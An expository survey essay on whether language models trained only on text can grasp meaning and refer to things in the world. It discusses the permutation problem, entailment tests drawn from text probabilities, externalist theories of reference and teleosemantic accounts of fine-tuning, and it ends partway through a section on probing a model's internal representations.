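Someone who writes "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is much more likely. A model that predicts text well has to give these three continuations different probabilities, and the differences depend on what the sentences mean.

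Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning from text to astronomy. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's position because gravity produced the moon's movements. Human concepts likewise produced the text, so a learner might be able to work back from the text to the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but the shapes it predicts often leave room for one in exactly the right place.

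Guerzhoy also uses the example of astronomy, and adds that scientists choose among theories by preferring the simplest one that fits the evidence. The octopus could do the same with theories about life on land. Without such a preference, it would have a practically infinite number of theories to choose from.

These analogies count against premise 3 as a general rule, because learners often infer hidden causes from their effects. But an astronomer already knows that the numbers in her notebook are positions of the moon, whereas the octopus has to discover both the pattern in the messages and what that pattern represents. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) knew of no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language, but thought it far from obvious that they could.

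### The permutation problem

Piantadosi and Hill claim that having the right relationships among concepts "allows you to determine the reference". The strongest objection to this claim comes from a 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell by the mathematician Max Newman. Russell had argued in 1927 that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection of things can have any structure if it has enough members. For example, we can assign any seven people to the seven places in a family tree however we like, then define a relation that holds between two of them exactly when the tree connects their places. The existence of such a relation tells us only that there are at least seven people.

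Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language in *Models and Reality* (1980). He argued that however many sentences we accept as true, some unintended interpretations also make all of them true. The following year he published a version in which the words exchange referents.

Suppose a kitchen contains a mug, a kettle and a shelf. The mug and the kettle are on the shelf, and only the mug is chipped. Under the permuted interpretation, "mug" refers to the kettle, "kettle" to the shelf and "shelf" to the mug, and the meanings of the predicates change to match.

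| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the mug" | the mug | the kettle |
| "the kettle" | the kettle | the shelf |
| "the shelf" | the shelf | the mug |
| "is chipped" | true of the mug only | true of the kettle only |
| "is on" | holds from mug to shelf and from kettle to shelf | holds from kettle to mug and from shelf to mug |

On the permuted interpretation, "the mug is chipped" means that the kettle has the property now called "chipped". It does, so the sentence is still true. "The kettle is chipped" is still false, because "the kettle" now refers to the shelf, which doesn't have that property. "The mug is on the shelf" now means that the kettle has the new relation to the mug, which is true. The kettle isn't resting on the mug, but "is on" no longer means resting on something.

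The method works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation of them. Each name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and each predicate now applies to π(*x*) exactly when it applied to *x* before. Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "every". If we do this separately for every way the kitchen could have been, each sentence is also true in the same possible situations as before.

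Someone describing a kitchen would write the same sentences in the same order whether "mug" referred to mugs or to kettles, provided the meanings of the other words changed to match. A model would learn the same probabilities from those sentences in either case. So if a model's words had only their relations to one another, nothing would make "mug" refer to mugs rather than kettles.

The philosopher David Lewis defended the response that some interpretations are better candidates than others. Resting on something is a natural relation, so it is a better candidate for the meaning of "is on" than the artificial list of pairs produced by the permutation. Guerzhoy's preference for simple theories might help the octopus in a similar way. But the octopus doesn't start out knowing about mugs or kettles, and a simple theory of how "mug", "kettle" and "shelf" are related can still leave open which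 objects those words refer to.

Another response is that "mug" refers to mugs because mugs cause people to use the word. Putnam objected that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" like any other word. His objection seems to miss the point, because the proposal is that the causal connection itself fixes the referent, whether or not anyone describes it.

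If this is right, the permutation problem refutes the view that relations alone determine what words refer to, for people as well as for models. It doesn't show that text-trained models have only relations. People wrote the text because of things that happened to them, and a model's words might inherit their reference from this history.

A model may need very little help from outside the text to learn what words mean. If something fixes the ordinary meanings of "is on" and "is chipped" in the example, then "the mug" must refer to the chipped thing, "the shelf" to what it is on, and "the kettle" to the other thing on the shelf. In his teaching materials, Guerzhoy asks students how an octopus that can feel the tides might work out which words are about tides, and then perhaps follow conversations about physics. He calls the shared tides "cheating" because they give the octopus something besides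 form.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point about inferentialism, a close relative of conceptual role theory that holds that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it supports. Even an inferentialist account needs some interaction with the world to connect "this is a cat" to seeing a cat and to what the speaker does next.

### When can a learner work out meaning from assertions?

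Programmers also leave evidence of what their code means. They often write tests that contain assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value. For example, after setting x to 3, a programmer might assert that x equals 3. Programmers expect their assertions to be true, so a learner who reads enough of them might work out what the code does.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, investigated how far this could go. They gave their imaginary learner more help than any real text provides. It can pick any two expressions, *e* and *e*′, and any context *κ* (the surrounding code), and ask whether the two have the same value there. It always gets the correct answer:

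A(*e*, *e*′ | *κ*) = 1 if *e* and *e*′ have the same value in *κ*, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to turn each expression into a representation after finitely many queries. A second program, which can't make queries, is then given two representations and a context and has to determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If this always works, the learner can *emulate* the meanings of the language.

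Emulation is possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+2" has the value 4 in any longer sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and queries whether each one equals the given expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position as the expression's representation. "2+2" and "1+3" both get the position of "4", while "2+3" gets the position of "5". To compare two expressions, the second program only has to check whether their numbers are the same.

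This method would be far too slow in practice, but it proves that assertions can be enough in a limited sense. The learner represents "2+2" and "4" by the same position in a list, but that position need have nothing to do with the quantity four. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues require only that two expressions have the same representation exactly when they have the same value, and this would still hold if the values were permuted.

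Emulation can become impossible when the same expression has different values in different contexts. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues prove this with a family of small languages based on Python. Each language has a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program in the language defines a function that checks whether a number *n*, which varies between programs, is less than M. The learner has to find out when the function's result equals True.

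Suppose the learner asks about many values of *n*, the largest of which is 1,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, in which case the function always returns True, or it could be 1,001, in which case the function returns False from *n* = 1,001 onwards. Asking about larger values would leave the same ambiguity above the largest one tested. Since the learner has to stop at some point, no algorithm can succeed for every language in the family.

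The proof is correct, but it is less clear that the difficulty comes from a lack of grounding. A learner that could run these programs would see one True or False for each value of *n*, which it can already get from the assertions, and it could test only finitely many values. It needs M itself, which Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key. The learner can succeed if we tell it M, or if we set a limit on *n*, in which case it can find what it needs with relatively few questions.

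The definition of success is also strict, because a single error in any context counts as failure. People often make mistakes about language, and we still say they understand it. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues leave a more tolerant, probabilistic definition to future work.

Real text differs from the model in other ways that make meaning harder to learn. It contains only the assertions that people happened to write, and some of them are false. English is not strongly transparent, because "it" and "the dog" refer to different things in different places. What they refer to can depend on the speaker's surroundings, which the main model leaves out, as well as on the surrounding words.

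Disagreement among writers causes a further problem. Suppose two writers both think one sentence is false. They may also both think a second sentence is false, or they may disagree about it. In either case, at least one writer would say that the two sentences have the same truth value. A learner who finds out only that at least one writer would say this can't tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited questions. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this setup may be a natural way to model the mixed text that language models train on.

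They expect their negative result to extend to natural language, but they don't prove that it does. Text also contains kinds of evidence other than assertions.

### Recovering entailment from probabilities

What people leave out is another kind of evidence. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used it to argue for a more optimistic conclusion in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They look at entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

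They begin with very simple speakers, who choose at random from all the sentences they believe. If *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*, then

*x* entails *y* if and only if *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

In other words, after saying *x*, these speakers are as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. For example, suppose each speaker has ten true sentences to choose from. Those who have just said "I have two cats" have a one in ten chance of saying "I have a cat" next, and the same chance of repeating the first sentence. If only half of them have an orange cat, the chance of "One is orange" is one in twenty, so "I have two cats" doesn't entail it.

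Real people don't talk like this, so the second model is closer to Grice's account of conversation. Its speakers prefer sentences that give the listener more information, and they avoid long or complicated ones. For them, the test becomes

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares saying *y* with stopping. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* gives the listener nothing new after *x*, just as it gives nothing new after *y* itself. The only thing left to affect either ratio is the effort of saying *y*, so the two sides are equal.

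Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen originally claimed to prove the reverse as well, that equality always means entailment. They later published a correction saying that equality can also occur when *y* nearly contradicts *x*, so the test has some false positives.

The result applies to an ideal language model that has learned the exact probability of every text. Counting sentences in a corpus would not come close to those probabilities. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to work for four-word sentences, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that existing models would do this well enough. The test depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row, and training text contains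 few examples of that. In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, however, very simple models separated entailed from non-entailed pairs to some extent.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They scored each sentence pair by taking the logarithm of both sides of the equation and subtracting one from the other. Entailed pairs should score about zero, and other pairs higher. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment better than chance, but in the wrong direction. Entailed pairs scored higher than the others because the models assigned entailed sentences a higher probability as continuations.

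The reversed test worked better in models that predicted text better, and it improved as one model was trained. The original direction did work for some specially constructed sentences, such as ones that differed in whether they used "and" or "or".

One likely reason for the reversal is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched six kinds of text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. The proportion ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. Speakers who avoided redundancy should produce fewer than 0.01%. Nearly half of the examples were repetitions, such as a customer insisting that his beer contained "Not an orange- a lemon." About a third were summaries or conclusions.

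Speakers have a reason to repeat themselves when listeners miss things, but allowing for this didn't explain the reversal. Merrill, Wu and colleagues think the way people explain things may matter more, because they often give reasons before stating the conclusion that follows from them. They haven't shown that this accounts for the whole pattern, and they acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

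The experiment supports the general idea that text probabilities carry information about entailment, but not the specific theory, which predicted the wrong direction. The baseline comparison suggests that sentence length alone doesn't explain the result, but overlap in topic and wording might. A sentence that follows from another often shares its topic and some of its words, which could make it a likely continuation even for a model that has learned nothing about entailment.

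Even a perfect test for entailment would not solve the permutation problem, because entailment depends only on which situations make each sentence true, and the permuted interpretation of the kitchen keeps all of those the same. A learner that recovered every entailment would have most of what it needs according to someone who thinks that meaning consists of inferences, but it would still lack the referent according to someone who thinks that "mug" has to refer to mugs.

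### What researchers thought in 2022

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language-technology researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share was 67% when the model could also learn from other kinds of data, such as images or sensor readings.

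The main results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Researchers in the United States were overrepresented, and they were much more likely to agree with the text-only statement (61%) than researchers in Europe (31%). Respondents were deliberately given no definition of "understand" and were told to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may have been about the definition rather than what models could learn.

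## Can the words of a text-trained model refer to things in the world?

The permutation argument showed that a word's relations to other words don't determine what it refers to, but the word's history might. People called certain objects "mugs" and wrote about them, and a model learned the word from what they wrote. Whether that is enough for the model's word to refer to mugs depends on externalism about reference, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s for human speakers. It holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts the speaker may not know.

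### How people refer to things they know little about

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, introduce the view with the example of a student called Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke believes it and texts it to a friend.

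On an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Gödel fits Luke's description, so the theory implies that Luke has told his friend something true about Gödel. Intuitively, though, he has said something false about Peano. Cases like this persuaded many philosophers to give up the theory, though Koch (2025) notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that some still defend it with other kinds of description.

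In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes the referent of a name, as parents do when they name a baby. Other people then pick up the name from the parents, and still others from them, in a chain that can become very long. Someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him without being able to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

Putnam made a similar point about "elm" and "beech". Many English speakers can't tell the two trees apart. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam argued that this works because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

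He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Even so, the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

### Does a language model belong to the community?

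Mandelkern and Linzen compare a language model that reproduces a sentence containing the name "Peano" from its training text with ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand. The ants have said nothing about Peano, since no causal chain connects their tracks to him. The model's sentence is causally connected to Peano through the people who wrote its training text. If the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, its word refers to him, however little experience or knowledge the model has.

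Mandelkern and Linzen find it a reasonable first impression that models belong to such a community, because models use language with people in fairly ordinary ways, but they don't claim to prove it. Membership may also require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Such inferences connect words with words, which is the kind of connection models are best placed to learn.

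Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that words are connected to the world, so this argument can succeed even if Bender and Koller were right that nobody can learn from form alone how they are connected. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke never learns what connects the two and has a false belief about who Peano was.

Nobody could therefore discover what a model's words refer to by examining the model alone. If writers on Twin Earth produced exactly the same texts as writers here, developers on the two planets could train identical models, but "water" would refer to H₂O in Earth's model and to XYZ in Twin Earth's. Inherited reference also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gets everything wrong about Peano still refers to him, as Luke does.

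Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that he can refer to the mathematician Peano. If so, isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy wants to get out and presumably means something by his messages, so someone who doubts that models mean anything can accept that Izzy refers and deny that models do.

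Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already defended an externalist account in their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think the standard theories have "crippling anthropocentric biases" because those theories build in details of how humans happen to use names. They propose keeping a theory's general structure and removing those details. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants. They look for the meaning of its output "high risk" in the network's causal history and don't require the network to intend anything. For names, they borrow the idea of a mental file, a store of information that is about the person who is the source of most of it. The network's file on an applicant could then be about her even if parts of it were wrong.

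Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may apply to models without such changes. To justify the changes, Cappelen and Dever also need a principled way to decide which details are merely human. Otherwise, one could keep removing conditions until any system qualified.

Externalism also works better for some words than for others. Koch extends his account from names to what he calls paradigm terms, such as words for natural kinds. It is harder to see what a chain for "because" or "unfair" would lead back to. In a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but warn against generalising from it.

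### Does reference require an intention?

Kripke held that a name keeps its reference when it is passed on only if the hearer intends to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, his word does not refer to the emperor. Language models seem to fail this condition if they have no intentions.

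Koch assumes that models have no mental states at all and argues that their names refer anyway. He separates several things that Kripke's condition could require of someone who uses the name "Obama":

- She intends to refer to Obama himself, which requires her to know who he is.
- She intends to refer to whoever other people call "Obama".
- She has no intention of using the name differently from the people she got it from.

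The condition could also apply only when the speaker first picks up the name, or every time she uses it. The third reading is enough to explain the aardvark case, because the animal's owner intended to use the name differently. A system without intentions satisfies this reading automatically. Koch concludes that a model can inherit reference from its training text, and that its names refer to the same people and things as ours.

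A photocopier has no conflicting intentions either, so on this reading Koch's argument depends heavily on what he calls a "reference-sustaining" training mechanism. The argument has some merit, because training makes a model use "Obama" in the contexts where people use it, and if they had used the name for someone else, the model's sentences would have changed to match. But a model also learns from text about many different people called John Smith, so thousands of chains lead to its use of that name. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that drawing on many communities could make a model's reference indeterminate, and add that the same happens to people on a smaller scale.

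They accept that a speaker may need some implicit intention to use words as her community does, of the kind a small child might have. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention, which depends on what intentions require, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more skeptical. It accepts externalism but denies that externalism makes intentions unnecessary, since someone can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him. This seems to answer the examples. Luke's example shows that a speaker can refer with almost no knowledge, but Luke does intend to pass on what he read. An argument that models can refer has to show that the chain could preserve reference without any such intention. Human examples can't easily show this, because human speakers have intentions.

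Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. His alternative draws on J. L. Austin, the philosopher who studied what people do with words, such as promising or naming a ship. Koch has since replied, defending the Kripkean account.

### Libraries and librarians

The name "Peano" in a printed book refers to Peano, but the book only preserves what its author wrote and is not itself a speaker. A language model might likewise transmit reference from the people who wrote its training text without referring to anything itself.

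Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a copier reproduces a sentence some person meant, whereas a language model mostly produces new sentences. Such a sentence has no author whose thought could explain its meaning as a whole. The difference is real but may not be enough, because a new sentence can consist entirely of words with borrowed meanings.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald explore that possibility in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). "Bibliotechnism" is their name for the view that language models are a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, which passes on information but can't create new content. They first defend this view by arguing that even new text can have derivative meaning if the process that produced it is sensitive to whether its source text was intelligible. Language models meet this condition, since a model trained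 on gibberish would write gibberish. A model's sentences make sense because the human writing it trained on did, so its words can refer even if it isn't a member of our speech community.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise what they call the novel reference problem for bibliotechnism. Models sometimes use new names for new things. Suppose an AI agent is repairing a large program and finds a fault that nobody has noticed. It labels the fault "Kestrel" in its notes and later writes "Kestrel is back". The name seems to refer to the fault, but no human has ever used it that way, so the reference can't come from the training text.

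One defence is that "Kestrel" is short for a description whose words have borrowed meanings, such as "the fault that corrupts the backup file". Koch likewise allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by description. But something still has to make the name stand for that description, as a person's intention does when she introduces a name.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model might have intentions too, which would make it more like a librarian than a library. They appeal to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this theory, very simple creatures can have such states, which require neither consciousness nor intelligence. Someone who accepts it has an easy answer to the novel reference problem, and perhaps to Kripke's condition, but anyone who thinks that intentions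 require more than useful explanations still has to account for "Kestrel".

### What makes an internal state about something?

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the model's internal states instead of its community. If a state inside the model is about mugs and helps cause the model to write "mug", the word gets its meaning from that state. Their theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function. Their version has two conditions.

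The first is a causal-informational relation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But every effect carries some information about its cause, so Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a system must use the information. Smoke represents fire for an animal only if the animal acts on that information, for example by running away.

The second condition is a history of selection for carrying that information, which is meant to explain how a representation can be wrong. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never misrepresent anything. Selection gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function. Similarly, evolution favoured neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. When these neurons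 respond to the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see edges that nobody has drawn, they misrepresent the picture.

A text-trained model meets the first condition fairly easily, because the world has influenced what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), so even word order carries information about events. The model's link to the world is indirect because it passes through human writers, but people also learn much about the world indirectly, from one another.

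The second condition is harder to meet because it requires the model to have a function that it can fulfil or fail to fulfil depending on how things are outside the text. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on the text.

### How fine-tuning could supply the function

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. Unlike evolution, which relies on random mutations, training adjusts parameters in whatever direction reduces the error. But in both cases, a state can persist because of what it does.

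Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate how this might work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of fine-tuning. Judges compare two answers to a question and choose the more factually accurate one. Training then reduces the following loss, where *a* is the answer they chose and *b* is the answer they rejected:

loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − log (π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)) ] )

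Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before fine-tuning, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the loss falls to about 0.22.

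Suppose *a* gives the capital of Australia as Canberra and *b* gives it as Sydney. Over many such comparisons, training strengthens internal states that help the model answer accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states persist because they carry information about the world, which satisfies the second condition. A false answer then counts, much like the illusory edge, as a failure of a state whose function is to track the facts.

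Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states have content, since models already write impressively without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have internal states with content. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but their theory still has the surprising result that a model could write the same sentence about mugs before and after fine-tuning, and only the fine-tuned model might have a state that is about mugs.

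They accept the even stranger result that two models with identical parameters can differ in content. Suppose one model goes through ordinary training and fine-tuning, while a second only learns to predict text but ends up with the same parameters by coincidence. On their view, the second model lacks whatever content the first gained from fine-tuning, although the two behave identically. A model that acquired those parameters at random, without training, would have no content. On the Kripkean view, by contrast, the first two models could inherit the same reference, because they learned the same words from the same text.

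### When text prediction might be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes supply the function without fine-tuning. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. "The mug is on the top shelf" and "She had put the mug up high, out of reach" both make it likely that someone will soon fetch a chair. Keeping track of where the mug was would use a model's limited parameters more efficiently than memorising what follows each wording. Reducing next-token prediction error is also mathematically equivalent to compressing the text better, and the best compression often follows the structure of whatever produced the data.

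Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument to narrow domains, where a few rules determine what can come next. Their best evidence is a model that learned from records of a board game and seems to track the board. Ordinary text is much less regular, and they don't claim that the same thing happens with most of the subjects it covers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a prompt can create a temporary function. For example, researchers gave a language model colour words paired with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, such as [0, 100, 100] for "cyan", and then tested it on other colour words. Whether its numbers are right depends on the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the task in effect becomes the model's goal, and that the model selects internal states that serve it. But the model's parameters don't change and the states disappear when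 the task is over, so this selection is much weaker than the kind that gave hearts their function.

### Why images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, it needs neither images nor a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that adding these may not help its words refer. The model CLIP, for example, learns to match photographs with their captions. This training links words to visual information, but they doubt that it gives CLIP's states any function beyond matching. Some other systems attach an image encoder to a trained language model whose parameters stay fixed. Such a system keeps whatever reference the language model had, and the connection adds none.

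They apply the same reasoning to robot bodies. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new function from the robot's movements. Their later blog post distinguishes such systems from newer robot models whose training connects perception, action and success. That kind of training can select for states that carry information about the world.

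Their treatment of CLIP looks too strict given what they say about text. If a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the things the text describes, then a model can presumably match photographs of mugs with captions more efficiently by detecting mugs. Matching is a narrow goal, but so is predicting the next token. This objection doesn't affect their broader claim, which is only that pixels are not enough without a suitable training history.

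### Does a thermostat qualify?

An old-fashioned thermostat seems to meet both conditions. It contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms up, so the strip's shape carries information about the temperature. The thermostat uses that shape to switch the heating on and off, and manufacturers kept the design because it works. The thermostat can even make a mistake if someone puts a lamp next to it.

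Two readers raised similar cases in comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post. One pointed out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This doesn't count against the theory, which is about content, not understanding. The other asked a better question: what distinguishes a fine-tuned model from a simple industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it behaves successfully? One possible answer is that engineers design a controller's parts for known purposes, while a language model's internal states result from training, much as an animal's result from learning. However, people set the standard of success for both the controller and the model.

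The more consistent answer may be that the thermostat has a very simple kind of content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this without saying the thermostat has a mind. But then the claim that a language model has states with content is also modest, and the model must differ from a thermostat mostly in what it can do with those states.

### True, or only approved by raters?

The DPO formula includes which answer raters chose and which they rejected, but has no term for whether either answer is true. If raters wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the answer "Sydney" just as it would a correct answer. So perhaps training selects for states that track what raters will approve of rather than states that track the facts.

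*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) develops this objection within teleosemantics. It argues that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) emphasises that people can alter both the training text and the ratings as they like, so nothing guarantees that a model stays connected to the facts.

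Biology has a version of the same problem. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, and this behaviour evolved because such things were often flies. Its visual state could therefore be about flies or about anything small, dark and moving. Goldstein and Levinstein choose the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. But the choice matters here, because a model that repeats its raters' mistake about Sydney has failed if its function is to track the truth and succeeded if its function is to win approval.

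The objection is strongest where raters rely on their own opinions. It is weaker where they check answers against a map or a measurement, because the facts then influence which answer they choose. It is weaker still when a computer runs the model's code and rewards the model if the code works, because no rater's opinion of the answer is involved. However, success at that test gives a model states about programs rather than about mugs. For most everyday subjects, the theory holds only if raters' approval depends reliably on the facts, and how far it does will vary by subject.

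Even if the objection succeeds, a state that tracks human beliefs about mugs is indirectly connected to mugs through those beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world.

### Which part of an agent has the content?

Many current systems combine a language model with stored notes, search and other software tools. Suppose a household assistant writes "blue mug: cupboard 3" in a file and consults it a week later. The note carries information about the mug, and the assistant uses it, but training never selected the note, which was written afterwards. The note's function might come from the model's trained ability to write useful notes, or from the design of the whole system.

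Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this problem in the blog post and leave it open. They suggest that components may acquire content in different ways, depending on their histories and roles.

They also consider that a model's internal states may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. The state that leads a model to write "mug" might track some feature that is useful for prediction but only roughly coincides with being a mug. The word could then have different referents under the two externalist approaches. On Kripke's approach, the model's word "mug" would refer to mugs because ours does. If the word instead gets its meaning from the internal state behind it, it might refer to something slightly different.

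### Other views of borrowed meaning

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they draw on content that humans have already grounded. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, to compare how people and models get from content to claims about the world. A person can form a claim through her own dealings with the world, whereas a model relies on text that people have produced.

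Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this description and still say that a model's words refer, since Luke also depends on other people for the name "Peano". The disagreement is partly about what Luke himself contributes. He had grounded many other words through his own experience before he read about Peano, and Harnad would say that this grounding lets him borrow the name. Externalists need to explain why a system could borrow all its words at once. Izzy is meant to be such a case, so their argument depends heavily on how similar he is to a model.

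Reto Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that the grounding problem applies to language models. He traces it to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language. Those symbols would need to get their meaning from somewhere. But words in a public language already have meaning through the norms that govern how people use them, and he sees no good reason to think that a language model also contains an inner language. But Koch cites him elsewhere as arguing that models can't yet perform speech acts, such as making a promise.

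Gubelmann's argument works well against the claim that a model's sentences must be meaningless because its inner symbols are meaningless. It does less to undermine Coelho Mollo and Millière's question, because we can ask whether a vector carries information about mugs, and whether training selected it for that, without assuming that the vector is a word in an inner language.

Rhee (2026) holds that language models can refer only derivatively, through learned profiles. If a profile records only how people use a word, the permutation argument implies that the profile can't connect the word to the world by itself, so the connection has to come from the people whose use it records.

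Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, also defends derivative reference but bases it on the intentions of a model's designers. Unlike Koch, he thinks a model's names don't belong to human chains of communication, but he argues that its answers can still be true or false because of what people built it to do. Similarly, "The 9:15 to Leiden" on a railway departure board refers to a particular train even if the engineers who built the board never thought about that train, because they intended the board to inform passengers about departures. On this view, a chatbot built to answer questions could refer to Peano, while a program built only to fill blank pages with realistic text might not, even if both contained the same language model.

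## How much of the world's structure do models recover from text?

Piantadosi and Hill proposed judging a model by how its internal states relate to one another. Several research groups have tried this by taking something with a known structure, such as colours, a game board or the map of the world, and looking for the same structure inside a model trained on text.

### Three ways to look inside a model

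A probe is a small model trained to read a property out of another model's vectors. For example, a researcher could train a probe to predict latitude from a language model's vectors for 800 city names, then test it on 200 others. If it predicts their latitude well, the vectors contain information about latitude. Many probes are linear, which means they only multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. A linear probe can compute little by itself, so its success is better evidence that the information is in the vectors. Researchers also train the same probe on shuffled labels, or on vectors from a network with random parameters, to see how much of the accuracy remains.

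Another method, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances between the same items in two spaces. The example below uses invented distances between three colours, first in a space that reflects how people see colour and then among a model's vectors for the colour words.

| Pair | Human colour space | Rank | Model's vectors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 40 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
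| red–blue | 110 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| orange–blue | 130 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The units differ, so only the order of the distances matters. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, takes the rows two at a time and checks whether both spaces put them in the same order:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of comparisons)

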